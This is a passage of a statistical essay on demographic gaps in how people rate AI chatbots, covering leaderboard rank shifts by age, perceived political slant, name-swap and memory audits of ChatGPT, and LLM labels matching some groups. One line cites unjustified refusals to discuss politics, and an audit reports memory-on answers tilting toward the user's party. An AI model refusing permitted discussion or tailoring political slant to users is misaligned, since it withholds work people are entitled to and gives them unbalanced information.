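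Such a study needs raters from each group to judge the same items. Researchers should include some items that concern one of the groups and some that concern neither, and label them before collecting ratings. The study wouldn't have to be very large. If 100 people from each of two groups rated 25 items of each kind, and ratings varied as they do in DIVE, it would have 80% power to detect an overall gap of about 0.24 points between the groups, or a difference of about 0.11 points between the gaps on the two kinds of item. The second figure is smaller because each person's general severity cancels out when we compare their ratings of both kinds. Both figures are best cases, and the study would need more raters if people within a group differ in how strongly they react to content about it, as Sachdeva and colleagues found.

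Asking some raters to rate the same items again a few weeks later would show how much of the residual disagreement is noise that no characteristic could explain. Researchers could also ask raters about their moral values, which Saakyan and colleagues say earlier work has found to predict safety ratings better than demographics do. They use countries instead because measuring each person's values is expensive. A model could then predict the ratings of people left out of its training data, first from their values and then from values and demographics together. If adding demographics did not improve the predictions, even for content about the rater's own group, that would suggest demographics had predicted ratings only because they correlate with values.

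## Chatbot rankings by age, ethnicity and party

Group differences that explain about 1% of the variance in ratings can still reorder a leaderboard, because a small change in a model's score can change its rank. HUMAINE is a public leaderboard designed to show how rankings differ between groups. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant voted for model A, model B or a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities: task performance; communication style; fluidity of interaction; and trust, ethics and safety.

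The study recruited from 22 strata, groups such as British people over 55, Hispanic Americans or Republicans. The strata overlap because the same person can belong to one by age, another by ethnicity and a third by political leaning.

All three authors work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. Prolific lets clients choose their raters by demographics, according to its page *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, so it has a commercial interest in finding that demographics matter. It has since argued against that interest, as discussed below.

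### From votes to skills

Votes between two models avoid the differences in severity that made the gaps in DIVE hard to interpret, because a lenient rater who would give both models high scores still prefers one of them. But the votes don't measure how good either model is. If older people found all 28 models poor and younger people found them all excellent, the two groups could still vote identically.

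Some platforms let voters reject both answers. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. HUMAINE has no such option, so a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones. Adding the option would bring back a problem with rating scales, because voters differ in what they consider bad.

Raw win rates would be unfair to some models. An algorithm chose which models met, and it favoured pairs whose result was hard to predict, so strong models mostly faced other strong models. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating a skill for every model from all the wins and losses together. Petrova and colleagues use an extension, the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which also predicts ties:

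P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular rater:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's baseline skill, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and party. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on about the same scale as a single adjustment.

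For example, suppose two models have the same baseline skill and a young Asian Democrat compares them. Model A's adjustments are 0.12 for her age group, 0.04 for her ethnicity and 0.01 for her party, and model B's are all zero. Then η is 0.17 / √3 = 0.098. If ν is 0.22, which gives a tie rate of 10%, model A has a 49% chance of winning, a 10% chance of tying and a 41% chance of losing. Counting a tie as half a win, its expected score is 54.4%. If ν is 3.71, which gives a tie rate of 65%, its expected score is only 51.7%.

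The statistical model partially pools the adjustments and estimates their spread, τ, separately for age, ethnicity and party. The prior mean of τ is 1/12. At that value, a typical adjustment changes a chatbot's share of the points against an equal opponent by about two percentage points, so large group differences are unlikely under the prior.

The model adds the three adjustments together, so it assumes that age has the same effect among Democrats as among Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the UK, they attribute 49.7% of the variation between combinations of party and ethnicity to interactions, the largest of which is 8.5 percentage points. But one of these groups, Black supporters of Reform UK, has only 26 observations, so a tie rate of 10% would have a standard error of 5.9 points. The smallest American groups have about 170 observations, which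 gives a standard error of 2.3 points at the same tie rate, while the largest American interaction is 2.0 points. Much of the apparent interaction could therefore be noise. Tie rates also can't show whether these groups prefer different models.

### Weighting to the census

Recruiting similar numbers for each stratum makes groups easier to compare, but it leaves the sample with too many people from small minorities and small parties to represent the public. Petrova and colleagues correct the overall leaderboard by post-stratification, which means weighting each group's results by its share of the population. In their model, the weights apply to the adjustments:

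population skill = θ + (weighted average of the adjustments for age + the same for ethnicity + the same for party) / √3

Suppose a model's adjustments are 0.12 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and −0.12 for the oldest. With equal weights, they cancel out. If the population shares are 28%, 33% and 39%, the weighted average is −0.013, which lowers the model's expected win rate against an equal opponent by about a third of a percentage point. Even a clear preference among the young would barely affect the overall score, unless the sample and the population had very different age structures.

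Weighting can correct the share of people over 55 in the sample, but it relies on the assumption that those who take paid online studies judge chatbots as other people their age do. A smaller concern is that Petrova and colleagues don't name the source of their party weights, which can't be either country's census because neither records party support.

### How three points become five places

A model's rank within an age group differs from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for party. Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

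A model's rank is one more than the number of models with a higher skill, so how far it moves when the model's score changes depends on how close the competitors are. Suppose the models ranked 10th to 15th win 52.0%, 51.5%, 51.0%, 50.5%, 50.0% and 49.5% of the points. If one group gives the 15th-ranked model three percentage points more, it rises five places to 10th. If the same group gives three percentage points less to a leader that is six percentage points ahead, the leader stays first.

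Petrova and colleagues report 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per stratum. Each comparison involves two of the 28 models, so the average model takes part in about 130 to 190 of them. In 150 comparisons, a three-point difference in win rate is four or five votes. At these sample sizes, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 7 to 9 points before partial pooling narrows it.

This margin is somewhat uncertain because the published counts are ambiguous. The 119,890 judgements, at five per comparison, come from 23,978 comparisons. That is about one per participant, so repeated ratings from the same people are a much smaller problem than in DIVE. But the counts for the 22 strata add up to at least 40,656. Either many comparisons belong to several strata, or each comparison is counted twice, once for each conversation. In the second case, the average model has half as many comparisons per stratum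 and the margin is 10 to 12 points.

Leaderboards with far more votes also have fragile ranks. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the votes with the most influence on the rankings in Chatbot Arena, a public site where anyone can compare two models. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, and without them it overtook another version of GPT-4. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect, but the result shows how close the top two models were. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

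Statisticians can express this uncertainty with confidence sets for the ranks. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, first put an interval around the difference between every two models, wide enough that all the intervals should be right at once. They then bound each model's rank by counting how many models are reliably better or worse. If four of the 28 models are reliably better than a given model and six are reliably worse, its rank lies between 5th and 22nd. Applied to votes from Chatbot Arena, the method couldn't separate many models that had different ranks.

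Sets of this kind would be wide in a single HUMAINE stratum. With 150 comparisons per model and no pooling, two models would need to differ by about 11 points in win rate for an ordinary test to separate them. Ranking all 28 models involves 378 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises the required difference to about 22 points. Pooling would reduce both figures. Petrova and colleagues put intervals around the overall scores and acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, but they give no intervals for the average shifts of 2.8, 1.3 and 1.5 places. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports that most rankings appear as single values with no measure of uncertainty.

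### Shuffling the age labels

An average shift can't be negative, and chance will make it positive even if all groups have the same preferences, so we need to know how large a shift chance would produce. Suppose 28 models have true win rates evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, the same in every group, and each group's estimates have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Chance alone would then move a model by about two places on average. Partial pooling would reduce this shift, perhaps by a lot, but the size of the reduction depends on τ, and Petrova and colleagues don't report their estimates of it.

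An analyst could answer the question directly by shuffling the labels, as Movva and colleagues did with GPT-4 and the DICES raters. The analyst would randomly reassign the age labels among participants with the same country, ethnicity and party, keeping each person's votes together, then refit the whole model, including τ, and recalculate the average shift. Repeating this a thousand times would show how often shuffled labels produce a shift of 2.8 places or more. The same procedure would work for ethnicity and party.

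Petrova and colleagues don't report such a check. Neither does Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report with data up to June 2026. The votes are public, so other researchers could run the check.

Until someone does, comparing the three characteristics gives a rough idea. The strata are of similar size, so noise alone should move ranks about as far for age as for ethnicity or party. Age moves them about twice as far, which suggests that at least part of the age difference is real. This isn't conclusive because the model estimates τ separately for each characteristic. If its estimate for age were too high, the model would shrink all the age adjustments too little, and every age group's ranking would move further.

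Even a shift well outside the shuffled range would not show that older and younger people want different things from a chatbot. Participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the ranks could differ because, for example, older people asked more about health and some models are better at health questions. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the post that launched the leaderboard, lists the connection between topics and demographics as future work. Comparing the age groups' votes within each topic would be a good start.

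### A 29% rise, or 2.8 percentage points

Older participants also chose "tie" more often. For the overall winner, the tie rate was 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a 29% rise in indecisiveness.

The difference is 2.8 percentage points, or about one extra tie in every 36 comparisons. The 29% comes from dividing 2.8 by the youngest group's tie rate of 9.7%, and it is large mainly because ties are rare. We could equally divide the same 2.8 points by the 90.3% of comparisons in which the youngest group picked a winner, and report that the other group picked a winner 3% less often.

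Cohen's h measures the difference between two shares without depending on which of the two outcomes we count:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

For 12.5% and 9.7%, Cohen's h is 0.09, less than half of the 0.2 that Cohen called small. On task performance, ties rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest. The relative rise is smaller, at 22%, but the absolute difference is larger, at 7 percentage points, and h is 0.15. Comparing only the relative rises would wrongly suggest that the age groups differ less on task performance.

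The difference in overall tie rates is probably not due to chance. With about 4,000 comparisons in each age group, its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.2 points, and with half as many it would run from 0.9 to 4.7.

The cause is less clear. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should do, and that the differences they see between models are less noticeable to older people. But the questions may also have differed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where two models can easily give the same answer. The gap in strength between the two models made little difference. If older participants asked somewhat more easy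 or factual questions, they would have had more ties even if they applied the same standards as everyone else.

They may also need a bigger difference before they name a winner, which would be a response style. Prolific found that some people consistently call more ties than others. Given one comparison that ended in a tie and one that didn't, its predictions rated a tie as more likely for the first 56% of the time. Adding the rater's voting history raised this to between 65% and 70%. Having people compare two models doesn't remove this habit, and the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model doesn't account for it, because ν varies between the five questions but not between age groups. The effect on the overall winner rankings is probably small because so few of those votes were ties. It could matter more for trust, ethics and safety, where 65% of votes were ties.

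### What holds up

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is well supported. It has an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots overall, and it also came first among people aged 55 and over in both countries. Lower ranks deserve less attention than they get. Tom's Guide, a technology website, headlined its article on the launch *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*, but the headline doesn't show how many nearby ranks the votes could support equally well.

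Age probably affects preferences more than ethnicity or party, since it was the largest source of disagreement in both the launch post and the paper. The order of ethnicity and party isn't reliable. In the launch post, Prolific described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between parties, but in the paper the shift is slightly larger for party. The post may have used another measure, but a difference of 0.2 places is too small to interpret.

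The finding that age matters is much more certain than the figure of 2.8 places or the ranks of particular models in particular strata. Magistral Medium's fall from second to tenth in the UK is the paper's most extreme example. Extreme examples tend to be partly due to chance, so this one should be reported with its own uncertainty interval.

The votes measure which models each age group prefers, not how well the models serve either group, so they can't support the launch post's claim that models are "not serving younger and older users equally well". The post also says the differences weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

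In its later report, Prolific says that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but this figure refers to how much people write in their optional comments, which Prolific uses as a measure of engagement. A separate analysis found almost no relationship between demographics and whether people judge a model on all its qualities or only some. Neither result measures how well age predicts which model someone will choose.

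The report is more convincing when it explains how small differences between people can produce visible differences in rank. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank higher in the United Kingdom. Prolific explains that when neighbouring models are nearly tied, a slight tilt in each person's choices, averaged over thousands of people, is enough to move a model several places. Its leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers. A comparison of younger and older people could do the same and report only the models that change tier.

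## Perceived political slant, and when a gap supports a claim of bias

HUMAINE's participants voted for the model they preferred, and people can prefer one chatbot without thinking that another is biased. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about bias directly. They put 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty, to 24 language models from eight companies, and 10,007 Americans judged whether the answers favoured one party.

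Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements, about 18 per respondent, from head-to-head comparisons of anonymised answers. Respondents chose which of two answers was more biased, or picked "both" or "neither", and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. If one person's judgements correlate at 0.2, as in DIVE, the design effect is 4.4, and the sample is equivalent to about 41,000 independent judgements. Chance therefore has little influence on the overall averages.

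### A left lean in nearly every model

Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers indicate a Democratic lean. Respondents saw its answers as leaning left on 27 topics and neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and respondents saw its answers as leaning left on six topics, right on three and neutral on 21.

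If a Democratic slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a Republican slant as 1, an average of −0.17 means that the share of judgements finding a Democratic slant was 17 percentage points larger than the share finding a Republican one. Those shares could be 17% and 0%, or 50% and 33%, so it helps to report both, along with the share finding no slant. Averages can also hide slants that cancel out, as some of Gemini's do. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small overall lean can be the net result of extreme views on different topics.

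Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. We can't tell much about the size of the gap from these counts, because a company can be included whether its average is −0.01 or −0.20. Some of the averages may not differ reliably from zero. Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral overall, yet at least one of the two companies must be among the Democrats' seven.

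Harrison adds that respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. That ratio is unstable because Google's average is close to zero. If the averages were −0.12 and −0.03, a change of 0.01 in Google's would change the ratio from four to three or six.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later wave that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most left slant, while independents and Democrats saw less. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models that Hall compares by party, so the essay's opening claim that even Democrats found it in almost all models is too strong for this wave. The two waves covered different models, so the change from seven of eight companies to three of five models doesn't show that AI answers became more neutral. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, was now rated the most left-leaning.

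In the first wave, the researchers also instructed models to answer neutrally. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, but they had seen more of it to begin with. If the instruction halved perceived slant for everyone, an average of −0.20 among Republicans would move 0.10 closer to zero, and an average of −0.06 among Democrats would move 0.03 closer.

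### Agreement on direction and the hostile media effect

Partisans tend to see balanced coverage of a dispute as hostile to their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the reports favoured the other. Researchers have begun to ask whether people react to AI the same way. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), a study in China, varies whether a domestic or a foreign chatbot corrects climate misinformation.

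A simple model shows how the effect would influence ratings of slant. Let s be an answer's actual lean, with negative numbers for left, and let h be the size of the hostile media effect in each party:

Republicans' average = s − h

Democrats' average = s + h

The table applies this to two invented answers, with h = 0.07.

| | Actual lean | Republicans' average | Democrats' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
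| Neutral answer | 0 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Left-leaning answer | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

The gap between the parties is 2h for both answers, so it depends only on the readers. The answers differ in the direction of the Democrats' average rating, which leans right for the neutral answer and left for the left-leaning one.

If the effect is stronger in one party than in the other, the midpoint between the two averages no longer equals s. But if Democrats tend to see answers as more hostile to them than they are, their average is too far to the right, and the actual lean is at least as far left as they report. Their agreement with Republicans that the answers lean left is therefore stronger evidence about the answers than the gap is.

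Agreement between the parties is weaker evidence if both expect a left lean. People who have often heard that AI is "woke" may notice left-wing phrases more readily, whichever party they support. Expectations can strongly affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models for three tasks after seeing a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Their ratings followed the description more than the model's performance. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names, which rules out a reaction to a particular brand but not an expectation about AI in general.

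A shared expectation that shifts all ratings equally cancels out when we compare models. The difference of 0.15 between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stays the same if every rating is 0.05 too far left. The shift also cancels out when we compare ordinary and neutral answers. These comparisons are good evidence that respondents reacted to the text, but they can't show exactly where neutral is on the scale.

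The gap between the parties also depends on how readily people call an answer slanted, which is a problem of measurement invariance. Suppose both parties perceive the same slant in the answers, normally distributed with a mean of −0.2 (negative is left) and a standard deviation of 1. Republicans report a slant if it exceeds 0.5 in either direction, and Democrats only if it exceeds 1. Republicans then rate 38.2% of answers "left" and 24.2% "right", for an average of −0.14 when left is scored −1, right 1 and neither 0. Democrats rate 21.2% "left" and 11.5% "right", for an average of −0.10. The different thresholds create a gap, but they can't turn a perceived left slant into a reported right slant if each party uses the same threshold for left and right.

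### Slanted, inaccurate or unfair

An answer may seem slanted because the facts support one side, and an answer that nobody finds slanted may still be bad. In 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to the user. Hall uses this example to argue that neutrality and truth are different goals, and told Harrison that what users consider neutral may not be factually correct.

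Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve. They point out that Republicans, Democrats and independents all see slant on many topics, so they don't think respondents are mistaking objective information for partisanship. They present perceived slant as one criterion among several. In Fox Business, they add that they wanted to find out how users perceive the models, not to judge the companies' motives.

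The reply works better for the death penalty than for tariffs, which were also a topic, because the effect of tariffs on prices is largely a factual question. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats doesn't fully answer the objection either, since both may notice that a true statement helps the Democrats. To test this, experts could check the factual statements in each answer, and researchers could then measure how much slant respondents still perceive in the answers whose facts are correct. Hall told Harrison that the team plans to study questions on which the facts are clear.

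To claim bias, a researcher needs a standard that an answer can fail. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias even when every fact is correct, along with unjustified refusals to discuss politics. Harrison describes an Alibaba model's answer that called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. That answer fails OpenAI's standard whatever Republicans and Democrats think of it. The standard is open to dispute because, as Harrison notes, giving both sides equal space can favour the status quo.

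### Three claims and the evidence they need

Readers may take a reported gap between groups of raters to mean that the groups judge the same output differently, that an AI system gives the groups different outputs, or that a label or AI judge matches one group's ratings more closely than the other's.

| | Raters judge the same output differently | The system gives users different outputs | A label or AI judge follows some groups more |
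|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison needed | Two groups' scores of the same items | Answers to the same request when only the user changes | Agreement with each group on the same items |
| Comparable scale use | Both groups use the categories alike | The judge scores all users' answers alike | Groups choose each label equally often, or the analysis adjusts for it |
| Standard needed to claim bias | What a correct or fair output would be | Which differences between users are acceptable | Whose judgement the label should represent |
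| Replication | New raters | New users and requests | New datasets and raters |
| Rival explanations | Different expectations, unusual recruits | Random variation between answers, different requests | Disagreement within a group, unusual raters |

For all three, researchers also need to show that the difference exceeds the smallest effect of interest.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall have good evidence that Republicans and Democrats judge the same answers differently. Republicans reported more left slant in both waves, and random variation can't easily explain a difference in samples of this size. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from perception and how much from people's readiness to call an answer slanted. Even a gap entirely due to perception would not show which party is right, if either is.

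### Different answers for different users

The study can't show whether ChatGPT treats Republicans and Democrats differently, because respondents from both parties judged the same collection of answers. To test that, researchers have to keep the request the same and vary the user's party.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. The method comes from research on discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

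ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so one difference between Mary's answer and John's proves nothing. Eloundou and colleagues used another AI model to look for harmful stereotypes in each pair of answers. They then subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

net rate = share of pairs with the stereotype − share of pairs with its reverse

Suppose ChatGPT suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John in 12 of 1,000 pairs, and the reverse in 11. The net rate is 0.1%, although the suggestions differ within 23 pairs.

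For gender, the rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of English prompts. It was higher when users asked for a story, a task on which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Users with female names also received friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

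A net rate of 0.1% is 1,000 in every million pairs, and whether that is acceptable depends on which stereotypes appear and where. The rate is higher in stories, which the low overall rate does not show.

This method also changes only the name, so if women and men ask about different subjects or write in different styles, and the chatbot responds worse to one style, it will not detect the difference. The findings on race are less certain than those on gender, because the AI model's ratings of racial stereotypes matched human ratings less closely.

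*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton audit, used real accounts instead. Just before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the answers from −3 for the Democratic side to +3 for the Republican side, without knowing which answers had used memory.

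The researchers measured the distance between scores with and without memory, then subtracted the distance between two answers given under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The judges found open endorsements of a candidate in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

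The 0.12 understates how far memory typically moves an answer, because most of the distance between any two answers is random, and adding a modest shift to a large random difference increases the distance only a little. For example, if answers given under the same setting are normally distributed, with half the standard deviation of all the answers, two of them will differ by 0.56 standard deviations on average. To raise that to 0.68, memory would have to shift every answer by about 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.4 points. Since the average shift towards the user's party is only 0.10, about 60% of the answers would move towards that party and 40% away from it. A different amount of random variation would change these figures, but the typical shift could still be several times the average one.

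The shift towards the user's party is less certain than the finding that memory changes slant. If the p-value for the shift is between 0.01 and 0.05, the lower end of its 95% interval is between 0 and 0.02. The results are preliminary, and the project plans further audits.

Both findings depend on AI judges. Hall reports that slant ratings by language models from 2025 often differed from Americans' ratings of the same text, though the judges in the audit are newer. If a judge scored every answer half a point too far left, the error would cancel out in the comparison between answers with and without memory. But the judges' scores might also depend on something more common in personalised answers, such as local references. Having Republicans and Democrats score a sample of the answers would show whether people notice the same shift.

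A shift towards the user's party could also come from the user's interests. If someone has often asked ChatGPT about drug prices, it may emphasise the candidates' positions on drug prices without inferring that person's party. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for advice on Japan's 2026 election, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. Changing a profile's stated policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographics moved them by 0.5 to 7.0.

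Invented users make it easier to identify the cause of a difference, because a researcher can change one characteristic at a time. *AI Pandering* (2026) audits ChatGPT and Grok this way, using AI systems to play users with different political views. The Princeton audit is more realistic, but we can't tell which part of a user's history changed the answers.

Even if memory moves answers towards the user's party, calling this bias requires a standard, for example that everyone who asks the same question about an election should get equally balanced information. The importance of the shift also depends on whether it changes readers' opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied this question for AI-written accounts of history in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. A similar experiment could show people the answers that the same user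 received with and without memory.

### Labels that match some groups better

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and a model could learn to label texts as one group would. Movva and colleagues had too few raters per group to determine whether GPT-4 does this. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had more raters per group. They used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash to label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They checked whether the model chose the same label as each human annotator, then used logistic regression to test whether agreement depended on the annotator's gender, race or education.

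Many differences were significant after a Bonferroni correction, but their direction varied. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in NLPositionality. Brown and colleagues report probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55 and conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

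Those probabilities appear to be regression coefficients converted to a scale on which 0.5 means no difference, rather than actual rates of agreement. If so, 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.22, and a model that matched 70% of one group's labels would match 74% of the other's. An odds ratio of 1.22 produces a difference of at most about five percentage points, so the differences are small under either interpretation.

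The significance tests are less convincing. The regressions don't include a separate effect for each annotator, so they treat many labels from one person as independent. They also count every human label three times, because each model labelled every text with three different prompts. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix either problem.

Within each dataset, the three models mostly agreed more with the same groups. Brown and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the differences come from the annotators or the task. But the three results aren't independent confirmations, because all three models were compared with labels from the same annotators.

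A model can agree more with one group than another even if its labels don't depend on the text. Suppose a model labels 80% of texts "not toxic" at random, while group A gives that label to 80% of texts and group B to 60%. The model will agree with group A on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of texts and with group B on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. This 12-point gap is larger than any that Brown and colleagues found. To rule out this explanation, researchers could check how well other human annotators agree with each group. If they also agree more with group A, the gap is not peculiar to the model.

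Disagreement among the annotators was a far better predictor of the models' agreement with them than demographics were. This is partly arithmetic, because if annotators split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", either label will match exactly half of them. The finding is therefore compatible with real differences between groups.

Brown and colleagues' results are evidence that these three models did not consistently favour majority groups, but the broader conclusion that no group has reason to worry goes further than the evidence. They compare white annotators with all others and men with all others, which could hide opposite differences among the groups they combine. They also acknowledge that four English-language datasets can't settle whether models are biased in subjective tasks.

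### Disagreement that needs representation

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement between raters mainly as error. Fleisig's doctoral dissertation at Berkeley uses disagreement among users as a signal for training and evaluating models that have to work for a whole population. On this view, two groups can both be right about an image or a political answer, and a developer who averages their ratings discards information.

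Averaging can also put a smaller group at a disadvantage even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. If 30% of group A and 80% of group B call an output unsafe, the overall share is 40%, and a majority rule will label it safe. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the share to 55% and change the label to unsafe. The ratings can't determine which weighting is fair. Anyone claiming bias against group B would therefore be objecting to the rule for combining ratings, and would need to argue that the rule should protect group B from this kind of output.

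The argument for representing disagreement is stronger for values than for facts. A developer could let users set their own filters if two groups disagree about how upsetting an image is. But it would make no sense to average two groups' views on the date of an election, or to give each group the date it prefers.

Political questions often mix the two, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall warn that personalising the answers can create echo chambers. Some evidence also suggests that users don't want partisan answers. In the later wave, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted. This could be partly because people call an answer slanted when they dislike it for some other reason. The instruction to answer neutrally is better evidence, because the researchers used it to change the answers, and respondents rated the neutral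 versions higher.

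## How to write up a small gap

Most readers learn about a gap from a sentence or two in an abstract or a news story. The invented study below shows how a writer can turn the same results into either a misleading sentence or a sound one.

### The plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether older people rate its chatbot's answers as more harmful than younger people do. Its researchers plan to show the same 20 answers to 300 people under 40 and 300 people aged 40 or over. Each person will score every answer from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("completely harmful").

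The researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest. In an older dataset, shifting the scores by less than 0.3 points hardly changes which answers the company's filter blocks, so they set the limit at 0.3. They also want the 95% interval to extend no more than 0.1 points either side of the estimated gap. In the older data, the raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.60, so each group needs

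n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.60 / 0.1)² ≈ 277 raters

which they round up to 300.

Age is one of eight comparisons they plan. The other seven divide the same raters by characteristics such as gender, education and military service. Before collecting any ratings, they preregister the study by posting their plan in a public registry. The plan lists all eight comparisons, the correction they will apply, the main analysis and the rules for excluding careless raters.

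Readers can use the registered plan to check that the researchers didn't pick the eight comparisons from a set of forty, or choose the limit of 0.3, to suit the results. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan. Researchers can still change the plan or run unplanned analyses, as long as they report them as such.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a guide for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), lists 20 questions to answer before running a human evaluation. The questions come from a longer form by Shimorina and Belz, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), and cover topics such as statistical power and the evaluators' background. None of them covers which groups the researchers will compare or how large a gap would matter, so researchers studying subgroups need to add both.

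### The results

The researchers recruit until 300 people in each group have passed the checks for careless answering. Another 21 younger and 34 older people fail them. The table shows how the raters who passed used the scale.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 30% | 24% | 12% | 4% | 2.30 |
| 40 and over | 26% | 29% | 27% | 13% | 5% | 2.42 |

The gap is 0.12 points. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.14, which gives a d of 0.11 and a probability of superiority of 0.53. Dividing by the standard deviation of the raters' averages instead would give a d of 0.20, so researchers have to say which standard deviation they used.

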